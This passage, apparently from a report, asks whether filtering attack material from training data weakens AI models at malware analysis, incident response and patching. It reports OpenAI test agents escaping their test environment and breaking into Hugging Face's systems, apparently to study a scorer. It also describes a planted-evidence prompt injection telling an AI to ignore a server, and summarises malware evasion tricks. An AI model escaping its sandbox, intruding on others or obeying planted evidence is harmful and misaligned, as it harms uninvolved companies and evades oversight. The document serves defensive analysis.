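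The analyst then runs the malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The malware tries to contact its C2 domain, which the company can now block. But a sandbox shows only what the program does during that run. Ballenthin and Raabe (2020), in *capa*, point out that this misses anything malware does only after reaching its C2 server, and they usually advise against connecting malware to the real internet.

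To see the rest, the analyst lets the program restore its hidden code, saves a copy from memory and reads it. The code can search for files, pack them into archives and send them out. The final report describes these abilities and lists the domain and the hash.

Not every analyst goes this far. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021) and classified 20 of them by their main aim. One collected hashes and addresses to block, twelve described behaviour, sorted malware into families or wrote reports, and seven tracked attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. Many had learned malware analysis on the job after working on networks, computer systems or vulnerabilities. Skills from those fields apparently transfer well, though the interviews don't show how much the analysts still had to learn.

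### Disassembly and decompilation

A disassembler translates a program's bytes into the processor's instructions, such as "add these two numbers" or "jump to that address if the result is zero". The translation is detailed but very long. A decompiler reconstructs something that looks like source code, with loops and conditions. It can't recover the names and comments that disappeared when the author turned the source code into a finished program, so a function called "steal_passwords" may come back as "sub_401130".

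Ballenthin and Raabe use a sample from a malware textbook to show what an analyst can learn from decompiled code. The program makes sure only one copy of itself is running, then connects to a fixed address. It compares the reply with the words "sleep" and "exec", and can start another program. They conclude that it is a backdoor through which a command-and-control (C2) server can run any program.

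They say that a basic understanding of programming and Windows is enough to follow these steps. Concluding that the program is a backdoor takes a little more knowledge, because legitimate remote administration tools also wait for commands and start programs. The analyst has to know what is normal for each kind of program.

### Five ways to hide

| Method | What it does | Trace it leaves | Usual response |
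|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Stores the program compressed or encrypted and restores it in memory | Little readable text, and memory that the program first writes and then executes | Let it unpack, then save the restored code |
| String encryption | Scrambles addresses, file names and commands until the program needs them | A small function that the program calls again and again with meaningless data | Work out what the function does and apply it to all the data |
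| Control-flow obfuscation | Makes the order of the steps hard to follow | A large loop that keeps choosing the next step, or conditions with only one possible result | Simplify the code with tools, or record the path it takes |
| Debugger check | Looks for the tool that analysts use to pause and inspect a program | Requests for debugging information, or a list of debuggers' names | Change the answer the program receives, or use a debugger that is harder to spot |
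| Virtual-machine check | Looks for signs of a sandbox | Questions about the hardware, followed by no activity | Make the sandbox look like an ordinary computer, or use a physical one |

Packing and obfuscation are easy to confuse. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes packed code, which can't run until the program has restored it, from obfuscated code, which can run as it is but is hard to read.

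*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) shows how obfuscation changes a short sorting program with one loop inside another. The obfuscator cuts the program into pieces and puts them all into one big loop, where each piece sets a number that determines which piece runs next. It also adds fake branches. The program still sorts correctly, but a reader can no longer see the two original loops.

Malware can use simple checks to detect a debugger. According to MITRE's *Debugger Evasion*, the password-stealing program Lumma Stealer checks the user's open window for the names of well-known debuggers. Other malware measures how long its own instructions take, because a debugger slows them down. *Automatically detect and support against anti debug with IDA Ghidra* presents a tool that marks such checks in the code for the analyst. The debugger in the CAPE sandbox relies mostly on the processor's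 own debugging features and hardly uses those of Windows, which gives malware less to detect.

Analysts can also use symbolic execution to find behaviour that a program hides behind a condition. A tool treats the program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would send it down each branch. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which one such tool recorded what 11 malware samples did, then reversed the conditions it had seen. This revealed 43 further behaviours without the tool having to recognise any particular trick.

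None of these methods proves that a program is malicious. Companies also pack and obfuscate legitimate software to make it harder to copy.

### What entropy can show

One quick test for packing measures how unpredictable a file's bytes are. A byte can have any of 256 values. If *p(i)* is the share of bytes with the value *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p(i)* log₂ *p(i)*

If all 256 values are equally common, each has a share of 1/256, and *H* = 256 × (1/256) × 8 = 8. Compressed and encrypted data come close to this maximum. Ordinary code scores lower because it uses some instructions much more often than others. Mantovani and colleagues measured an average of about 6.2 for the code of 1,000 Windows programs, about as unpredictable as a choice among 74 equally common values. Many tools treat code that scores above 7.0 as packed.

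A high entropy score may have an innocent cause, such as compressed pictures inside an installer. A low score can be misleading too. The simplest kind of encryption replaces each byte value with a fixed substitute. This makes the code unreadable but leaves its entropy unchanged, because each substitute occurs as often as the value it replaced.

Malware authors can also add padding, as some versions of the banking trojan Zeus did. Suppose an author takes encrypted data with an entropy of 8 and adds an equal number of zeros. Zeros now make up about 50.2% of the bytes, and each of the other 255 values makes up 1/512. The entropy is

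*H* = 0.502 × 0.994 + 255 × (1/512) × 9 ≈ 4.98

The packed data now look more orderly than ordinary code.

To find out how common such tricks were, Mantovani and colleagues ran 50,000 malware samples with an entropy below 7.0 in a virtual machine and watched for programs that executed code they had just written to memory. Over 30% of the samples were packed. The researchers also trained software to detect packing from all the static signs that earlier researchers had proposed, but it couldn't reliably identify the packed samples, so an analyst who wants to be sure has to run the program.

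### How capa turns experience into rules

Ballenthin and Raabe's capa is a free tool that reports what a program can do by looking for combinations of features in its code. One of its rules detects that a program can open a TCP connection, the usual kind of internet connection. The rule requires a call to one of two Windows functions and the numbers 2 (for internet addresses), 1 (for a continuous stream of data) and 6 (for TCP), all within a single basic block, a short run of instructions that the processor carries out in order.

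The capa rule contains nothing taken from malware, and it would also match a web browser. YARA rules mostly match particular bytes, so the capa rule is more likely to work on a new version of the same malware. But it only describes an ability, and the analyst has to decide whether that ability is suspicious.

According to Mandiant's *Extract capabilities from executable files*, capa comes with more than 890 rules written by expert reverse engineers. It may therefore warn an analyst about a technique they have never come across, as long as somebody has written a rule for it. It can also read recordings from sandboxes, which helps with packed programs whose code isn't visible in the file.

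### What changes with experience

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* studied how 16 reverse engineers work. They first got an overview of the program, then scanned its parts and finally tested specific ideas. They usually began with static methods and ran the program only in the last phase. Experience mattered in every phase, but in different ways.

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) measured some of these differences. They gave 39 novices and 33 experts two unfamiliar programs to read in disassembled form, and blurred everything on the screen except one basic block at a time. This let them record what each person looked at, over a total of 272 hours of work. The experts visited fewer blocks and dismissed 22% of them in less than two seconds, while the novices kept coming back to the same code.

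The experts' advantage thus came partly from knowing what to ignore. The researchers left packing out of the experiment because it would have favoured malware analysts over experts who look for vulnerabilities. They evidently thought that malware work requires some knowledge that other reverse engineers lack, but the experiment measured the general skill that both groups share.

### AI systems as reverse engineers

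The best AI models already have much of that general skill. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program used its own network protocol, and the other managed encrypted files. Humans and models could earn up to seven points for understanding each program.

| | Network program | File manager |
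|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

These three models took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the ten best humans took 75 minutes for the first and 47 for the second. On the network program, typically only 8% of the models' views were of code they had already seen, compared with 86% for the humans, probably because everything the models had read was still in their context.

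Weaker models sometimes made things up. In most of the runs that scored zero, the model submitted a full report after no more than two useful steps. Gemma 4, one of the smaller models, did much better on the network program when it received the whole decompiled program at once, scoring 6.8 compared with 3.2 when it had to fetch the code piece by piece.

Neither program was malware, and the models couldn't run them. The source code had also been public, so some models may have seen it in training. But the results are good evidence that a model can explain decompiled code with little or no knowledge of particular malware.

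Obfuscated programs are harder to analyse. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested nine models, all now old, on restoring readable versions of ordinary programs that had been obfuscated in up to six ways. The table shows results for three of the models, both specialised and general, at the heaviest level of obfuscation, scored by how closely their output matched the original program's meaning.

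| System | Preparation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | General training in reasoning | 62.9% |
| ChatDEOB | Further training on undoing obfuscation | 58.3% |
| ReCopilot | Further training on many other tasks with compiled programs | 54.6% |

General reasoning was thus more useful than specialised training when the obfuscation was severe. On malicious programs, models trained like ChatDEOB preserved the code's meaning best, while reasoning models made the code nearly 60% less complex. These scores measure similarity and complexity, so a good score doesn't guarantee that an analyst would draw the right conclusion from the restored code.

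How the researchers built their test may matter more than the ranking. They started with 2,092 solutions to programming exercises and used common obfuscation tools to produce more than two million test programs. A developer could make training data the same way and teach a model to undo obfuscation without showing it any malware.

Analysts also need general skills in cryptography, because malware often encrypts its strings. *CREBench* (2026) tested eight models on 432 tasks that involved identifying an encryption method in a compiled program, finding the key and reproducing the calculation. The best model scored 64 out of 100, compared with 92 for human experts. The models had trouble identifying the methods and often got stuck when they ran the programs. A filter aimed at malware shouldn't make models much worse at these tasks, because cryptography textbooks cover the subject.

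### Tests on real malware

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that tries to determine without help whether a program is malicious. The system identifies the file type, maps the program's structure, then has a language model examine each function in turn with decompilers and other tools. It records the evidence for each finding, and a separate check compares its claims with that evidence and with statements from human experts.

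| Test files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other automated systems couldn't classify | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test is more realistic because its files were newer than the language models' training data and Microsoft had set them aside for human experts. Project Ire was usually right when it called a file malicious, but it missed about three-quarters of the malware.

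The system, like a detection rule, would be less precise where malware is rarer. Judging by the three figures for the second test, roughly half of the files were malware. If only one file in 100 were malware, the system would raise about 15 false alarms for every malicious file it caught. Microsoft would therefore do best to use it on files that already look suspicious.

Malware analysts need to know harmless code as well as evasion tricks, as one of Project Ire's mistakes shows. In a program that shut down antivirus software, Project Ire found a function that could interrupt the program in two ways, and suggested that this was a defence against debuggers. The check marked the claim as unsupported. One of the two interrupts is also a standard way for Windows programs to stop after a serious error.

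Deason and colleagues tested how well models interpret recordings from a sandbox. They ran several kinds of Windows malware, including ransomware, password stealers and programs that disable security software, and produced 609 multiple-choice questions about the results. Each question had up to ten options, several of which could be correct, and partly correct answers again earned no credit. The models got 23% to 34% of the questions right, compared with 0.63% for random guessing.

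Models trained to reason at length didn't do much better than the others, although such training had helped a great deal in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that the models needed more practice with security data. This is plausible, and it would put a filtered model at a disadvantage. However, the models are old, and strict scoring hides answers that were nearly right. The questions also test both the ability to read a recording and general security knowledge, such as which precaution would best stop an attack.

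Researchers have rarely studied AI systems for the rest of the job. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found only two papers on malware analysis and none on detecting obfuscation. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) found no agent that focused on running programs and watching what they do, which is how analysts deal with many packed samples.

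### What a filtered model could still do

A model trained without malware could probably still explain decompiled code, calculate entropy, work out how a program decrypts its strings and untangle much of its obfuscated logic. These tasks mostly require knowledge of programming, mathematics and operating systems. It could also run capa, read the results and draft a report. But a crude filter might also remove many reverse engineering lessons, because they often use malware as examples.

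The model's ability to recognise malware families would decline more. It might describe the parts company's program accurately but fail to identify it as a new version of a well-known remote-control program whose users usually steal passwords next. Looking up the program's hash wouldn't help, because the version is new. A tool that compares its code with earlier samples might help, if the company has access to a collection of them.

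*BinXSight* (Liu et al., 2026) shows why this kind of recognition is hard to separate from understanding. The system correctly summarised a sample of Mirai, malware that floods websites with traffic, even though its function names had been removed. The flooding code may have been clear enough to explain without any background, but a language model could also have learned about Mirai from the many published descriptions of it.

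The most dangerous gap would probably be in recognising evasion tricks. A model trained on Windows programming would understand an open call to a function that returns debugging information, because Microsoft documents that function for ordinary programmers. It might miss a less obvious check, see that the program did nothing in the sandbox and call it harmless. With a short guide to common tricks, it would treat that result with suspicion, though it might still fail to recognise a new trick.

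A developer could measure these losses by training two models that differ only in whether their training data included malware material, then testing both on four sets of recent programs.

| | No protection | Packed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless programs | Tests ordinary code reading | Tests unpacking and untangling |
| Malware | Tests knowledge of malicious behaviour | Tests both together |

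The researchers would have to protect the harmless programs and the malware with the same tools, because otherwise the malware might be better hidden. They would score each model on the program abilities it found, the malware families it named, the claims it invented and the malware it called harmless. If a model failed to unpack a program, the researchers would give it the unpacked code and let it try again.

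If the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on both malicious and harmless protected programs, the filter would have damaged general reverse-engineering skill. If it did worse only on malware, the researchers could repeat the test with capa's results, a guide to evasion tricks and descriptions of known families in the prompt. Analysts could work around any gap this closed by adding the same material to their own prompts. If the filtered model still called more malware harmless than the unfiltered one did, the added material would not have made up for the experience missing from its training, and analysts would have good reason not to rely on its verdicts.

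## Reconstructing an intrusion in incident response

A malware analyst can explain what a program can do, but an incident responder has to work out what the intruder did with it from traces scattered across many machines and mixed with records of ordinary work. The survey *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the volume and variety of this evidence can overwhelm traditional methods, which makes language models attractive for analyzing it.

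### From traces to a story

At the parts company, the responder starts by preserving the evidence. The infected server's memory may hold the malware's decrypted code and a list of open connections, and both disappear when the machine shuts down. The responder therefore copies the memory before the disk, records a hash of each copy to prove later that nobody has changed it, and works only on the copies. The responder also saves the logs, because many systems overwrite them after a few weeks.

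The next job is to build a timeline. Clocks on different machines often disagree, so a login can seem to come before the theft of the password that made it possible. The responder corrects the times and merges the logs. An invented extract might look like this:

| Line | Time | Machine | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 10:12 | Invoice server | The file-transfer program starts a command shell |
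| 2 | Day 1, 10:13 | Invoice server | The server contacts an unfamiliar domain |
| 3 | Day 1, 10:41 | Invoice server | The shell opens a configuration file |
| 4 | Day 1, 10:44 | Database | The invoice program's account logs in |
| 5 | Day 3, 16:20 | Reporting server | The invoice program's account logs in |
| 6 | Day 6, 22:15 | Database | The administrator's account fails to log in 40 times, then succeeds |
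| 7 | Day 14, 01:50 | Database | The invoice program's account copies every customer record to the invoice server |

The responder begins with line 7, which set off the alert, and works backwards. Someone who knows that intruders look for stored passwords will notice that a shell opened a configuration file three minutes before the database login in line 4. The intruder may have found the password in that file and used it to log in. Without that knowledge, the login would look harmless, because the invoice program logs in to the database all day.

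If so, the intruder may have tried the same password elsewhere. The responder searches for other logins by that account and finds line 5. The invoice program does not need access to the reporting server, so this is probably how the intruder reached the second infected machine. The earlier search for the malware's hash and domain also found that machine, but it would have failed if the intruder had installed a different program there.

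Knowing a technique can also mislead the responder. Line 6 looks like someone guessing a password, but the administrator may have changed the password that afternoon, and the backup program may have kept trying the old one until somebody corrected its settings. A responder who assumes that an intruder controls the administrator's account has to suspect every machine in the company, and might spend two days checking them all. The responder can find out what happened by checking which machine the attempts came from and asking the administrator. Someone who had never heard of password guessing wouldn't have raised a false alarm here, but would probably also overlook a real attack.

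When responders think they recognize a technique, they should treat that as a guess, work out what else the logs should contain if it is right, and look for it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a match, because intruders delete logs and many systems never record the relevant event.

A responder should usually find the full extent of an intrusion before removing the intruder. If the responder cleaned only the invoice server, the intruder could return through the reporting server and would know that somebody had noticed. But the customer records are already leaving the network, so the company should block the transfer at once, even if this warns the intruder. It can then rebuild both servers together, change the database password and install the patch.

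### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to do the same work on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The intrusion, including the models' route to those systems, lasted from 9 to 13 July. The models reached five datasets that seem to be connected with the test.

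The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later.

AI helped detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses language models to separate real warning signs from daily noise, and that several signs taken together revealed the break-in. The company's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, makes the detection look less impressive. The system connected the signs but did not rate them as serious enough to alert the staff on call, according to *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the case by the software company ZenML.

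That delay may have made the intrusion worse. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) imply that about two-thirds of the attackers' actions took place on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The responders shut down the component through which the attackers had entered and cut off internal network access. They also recovered some of the attackers' own logs, which most responders never get, from an outside machine that the attackers had used as a base. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the team matched these logs with the company's own and recovered about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups. This agrees with the first disclosure's figure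 of more than 17,000 recorded events.

If one person had spent a minute on each action, reading them all would have taken more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face had AI agents go through the log, rebuild the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, list the passwords and other credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. Nobody repeated the investigation by hand to check that estimate, but it is believable given the number of actions.

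The team had first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, payloads and C2 traces. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on their own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside Hugging Face. Smaller firms might find it hard to do the same because the model has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

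### What decoding the traffic added

The attackers had compressed and encrypted much of their data, but the key had leaked into the logs. With GLM-5.2's help, the responders worked out the method and deciphered most of the payloads. According to noze, a plain search of the logs had found only about 25% of the secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, that the responders had after decoding the data.

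A company that replaced only the secrets from the plain search would have left three out of four still usable. Hugging Face also reduced that danger by replacing credentials even for systems the attackers had not directly accessed. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack.

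The responders also had to establish what the attackers had not done. They used network traffic records to rule out bulk copying from an internal database, and compared published software with its expected fingerprints to check that nobody had altered it. They found no access to customers' content apart from the five datasets. The only customer records the attackers read were technical data about searches.

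Hugging Face was less successful at working out the motive. It inferred from the traces that the attackers wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had access to OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked. The responders had a good record of the commands, but several motives could have explained them.

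In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described further behaviour that outside researchers had found in public traces.

### Refusal or missing knowledge?

In an interview for Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious payloads during an incident, and that open models let them work without asking permission. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

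Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, but the company's statement was more cautious. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It sensibly advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. The case shows that safeguards can hinder responders, but it doesn't show how many attacks they prevent, so it can't establish whether they are worth having.

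On 30 June, about two weeks before Hugging Face's investigation, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately set its classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, to block some requests that were probably harmless. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, a standard that a log full of real attack commands could hardly meet.

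OpenAI (2026) responded by giving Hugging Face vetted access to its models, but Hugging Face had begun its investigation with open models before the two companies were in contact. Vetted access is most useful to responders who obtain it before a break-in. It doesn't help a company unwilling to send stolen passwords to an outside provider.

The case supports a narrower conclusion about data filtering than those Delangue and Sacks drew. The hosted models failed because they refused, not because they lacked knowledge, so they might have been useful if they had been allowed to help. GLM-5.2's success suggests that forensic work needs a model that can interpret attack traces, but it doesn't show how much of that ability came from attack material in the training data.

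Some of the reconstruction probably required little attack knowledge. A model can learn from ordinary programming and cryptography texts how to put events in order, recognise compressed data and decrypt it with a key. Telling decoys from real damage and guessing what an intruder would do with a newly stolen password seem more likely to depend on having read about other intrusions. But GLM-5.2 had the logs, and some commands may have been clear enough for any good programmer to understand.

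As with malware analysis, researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model on an intrusion absent from both models' training data. Hugging Face's logs would no longer be suitable for testing a new model, because so much about the attack is now public.

### Forensic benchmarks

Benchmarks give a better idea of which parts of an investigation are hard for models. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on tasks that included examining network traffic, files and phishing emails.

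| Task | Results |
|---|---|
| Recovering documents and other objects from network traffic, medium difficulty | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 86.12%; GPT-5: 84.92%; all others below 60% |
| Work such as analysing binary or XML files, medium to hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 80.51%; DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini below 50% |

These models are now old, and newer ones have done well on similar work, such as the log investigations by Kassianik and colleagues. Some of the failures also had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o mini struggled with tasks that required navigating a file system, a skill that a filter for attack material should not remove.

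Even the better models had trouble completing whole investigations. Good scores on separate tasks may not be enough. If a model gets each of an investigation's ten steps right 86% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds in only about 22% of cases (0.86¹⁰). Responders can often notice a mistake and go back, so a model that checks its work should do better.

*IRCopilot* (2025) introduced a benchmark that divides 12 incident-response objectives into 130 smaller tasks, which makes it easier to see where an investigation goes wrong. Three experts, each with more than five years' experience, worked through the tasks independently. The researchers then adjusted the tasks to allow for different routes to an answer, since one responder could correctly start with the database login and another with the unfamiliar domain.

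Such a benchmark would test a filtered model well. At the parts company, the model might read every line of the log correctly but never suggest searching for other uses of the stolen password. A single score for the whole investigation would not separate these two skills. If a short note in the prompt didn't fix the problem, responders would have to direct the investigation themselves and use the model mainly to sort and decode the evidence.

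Responders would also have to protect the model from evidence planted to mislead it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) classifies attacks that use evidence to mislead investigations assisted by language models, and presents a proof of concept. For example, an intruder at the parts company could leave a text file containing an instruction for any AI system that reads it to ignore the reporting server. The responder can limit the damage by asking the model to cite the log lines behind each conclusion, checking the important conclusions by hand, and examining machines where the model found no sign of intrusion.

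## Checking patches, finding related flaws and ranking urgency

After the break-in, the developer who repairs the invoice server's program has to make sure the patch stops more than the one file name the intruder used, and has to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The parts company's administrator has to decide which of the other waiting patches to install first. All three tasks involve working out what an attacker could do with a flaw.

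### A repair that stops only the known attack

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed repair to plexus-utils, a programming library that can unpack archives. Suppose the invoice server uses it to unpack suppliers' archives into `/data/invoices`. In a file name, `../` means "go up one folder", so a file called `../escape.txt` would land in `/data` instead. An attacker could use this to overwrite files that suppliers should never be able to change.

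In 2016 the library's developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. This stopped the reported attack. But the check compared characters, not whole folder names, so it also accepted files in a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the first folder's name.

| Name in the archive | Where the file lands | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `may.pdf` | `/data/invoices/may.pdf` | Allows it | Allows it |
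| `../escape.txt` | `/data/escape.txt` | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| `../invoices_old/may.pdf` | `/data/invoices_old/may.pdf` | Allows it | Blocks it |

The 2025 version compares the path with `/data/invoices/`, including the final slash. The gap had existed for more than nine years, and rerunning the original proof of concept (PoC) would not have revealed it.

Brumley and colleagues' set of all the inputs that exploit a vulnerability also helps in checking patches. A good patch makes every input in that set harmless without changing the program's ordinary behaviour, but a PoC tests only one of them.

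A PoC can also stop working for an unrelated reason, such as a broken test machine. The patch check in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) guards against this by requiring the PoC to work on the original program, fail after the patch is applied, and work again after the patch is removed. All 23 patches in a small trial passed this check, but the 2016 repair to plexus-utils would have passed it too.

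Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch, a system that tests each repair by attacking it. One AI agent turns a description of a flaw into a proof-of-concept exploit, and another repairs the program. The attacking agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw. If it finds one, the repair has to stop that attack too. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a new attack in 41% of runs after the repair had stopped the original one.

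The researchers scored the final repairs with attacks that neither agent had seen. Repairs from a single attempt by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the developers' official fixes block, and P2Patch's repairs blocked 84.7%. Of the attacks that still worked after the official fix, Claude Code's repairs blocked 42.1% and P2Patch's blocked 62.5%. Attacking a repair therefore seems most useful for finding what the developers missed.

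Agents also tend to patch the place where a program crashes, even if the mistake is somewhere else. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. One part of mruby packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and another part crashed trying to read them. The agent added a check where the crash happened, which stopped the PoC from working. But similar input could still crash mruby elsewhere, and some harmless input could make it silently use the wrong arguments.

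Shen and colleagues then built a test of 213 repairs in which the mistake lies outside the functions named in the crash report, and tried 11 agents on it.

| What the patch had to pass | Success rate of the top three agents |
|---|---|
| The original PoC | Over 97% |
| Several crashing inputs | 75–82% |
| Several crashing inputs and checks of normal behaviour | About half |

The last step ruled out more of these agents' successes than the extra attacks did. Preserving a program's normal behaviour mostly takes knowledge of the program, so a lot of what the agents lacked had little to do with exploits.

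Some of the agents' success may also have come from memory. On an older set of public vulnerabilities, an average of 25% of their patches were very similar to the developers' own. A short patch may have only one obvious form, so similarity doesn't prove copying. But if models do rely on remembered patches, a filter that removed every document about a vulnerability would reduce their ability to write patches more than one that removed only exploits.

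### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated repair on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in 2025. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source programs written in C and Java. The finalists' systems then worked on these programs for about 143 hours without human help.

AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) rewarded patches much more than attacks.

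| Submission | Maximum points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | Cause a crash that the organisers could reproduce |
| Patch | 6 | Remove the flaw and pass tests of normal behaviour |
| Assessment of a bug report | 1 | Judge correctly whether the report is right |
| Bundle | 7 | Link the proof, patch and report that belong to the same flaw |

The value of the first three fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through earned 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. An incorrect bundle lost points. The organisers also multiplied each challenge's total by

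1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team that was right half the time lost only about 6%, but one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32%.

A proof of vulnerability only had to cause a crash, so it was a PoC rather than a working exploit. A patch counted as a repair only if it stopped every known proof for the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. One team's proof could therefore show that another team's patch was inadequate.

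Teams could also submit a patch for a flaw without proving that the flaw existed. In the semifinal, they had needed their own proof first. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a study of the competition, that the semifinal rule had disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but had trouble finding them.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, although Zhang and colleagues count 25. The average cost was about $152 per task.

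Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Much of the lead came from reliability, because Team Atlanta's system kept running after its closest competitors had stopped, so the ranking is poor evidence of which team knew most about attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also gave proofs of the planted flaws to two simpler agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Reviewers found mistakes in 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check, and in 26 of the other agent's 57. One patch stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. Others limited how many times a loop could run without fixing the cause of the endless loop.

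DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, saw evidence that finding a vulnerability may help a system repair it. This is plausible, since a proof of the vulnerability shows where to look. But several teams found flaws in the document library poi that none of them could patch, so being able to trigger a flaw is not always enough to fix it.

### Models that attack better than they repair, and the reverse

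*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how well AI models exploit software flaws and how well they repair them. The researchers first used five nonpublic software environments, so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Some contained flaws that the researchers had reported privately and that the software's makers had not yet patched. One was a protocol that the researchers had altered. Seven combinations of models and agent software tried both tasks and were scored from 0 to 1.

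| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The two scores have different criteria, so the size of each gap means little. But in C and D0, some attacks earned credit and no repair did. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on attack (0.600) than on repair (0.217), while GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on repair (0.233) than on attack (0.133). In a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores in both environments.

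Telling agents where the flaw was in the code raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five nonpublic environments. Asking GPT-6 Sol to review its repairs in a structured way, rather than giving it general instructions, changed the score in only one of nine comparisons.

Heldt and colleagues also asked three older models to write attacks and repairs for 209 publicly disclosed memory errors, giving them the same crash diagnostics for both tasks. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the flaw's observable effects, and a repair if it stopped them. The attack task was therefore closer to writing a PoC than to breaking into a system.

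| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

With the same agent software, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 40 fewer attacks than GPT-5.5 but only three fewer repairs. This suggests that a model can become much worse at exploiting flaws and still repair them about as well. If so, a filter that made models worse at attacking might only slightly reduce their ability to write patches.

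The comparison can't prove this, because GPT-5.3-Codex is not GPT-5.5 with the attack knowledge removed. Their training differs in many ways, and extra programming practice could have kept the repair score up. GPT-5.3-Codex may also have remembered some of the developers' patches, since the flaws were public. 161 successful attacks still show plenty of exploit skill, so the result is weak evidence of how a model with almost none would perform.

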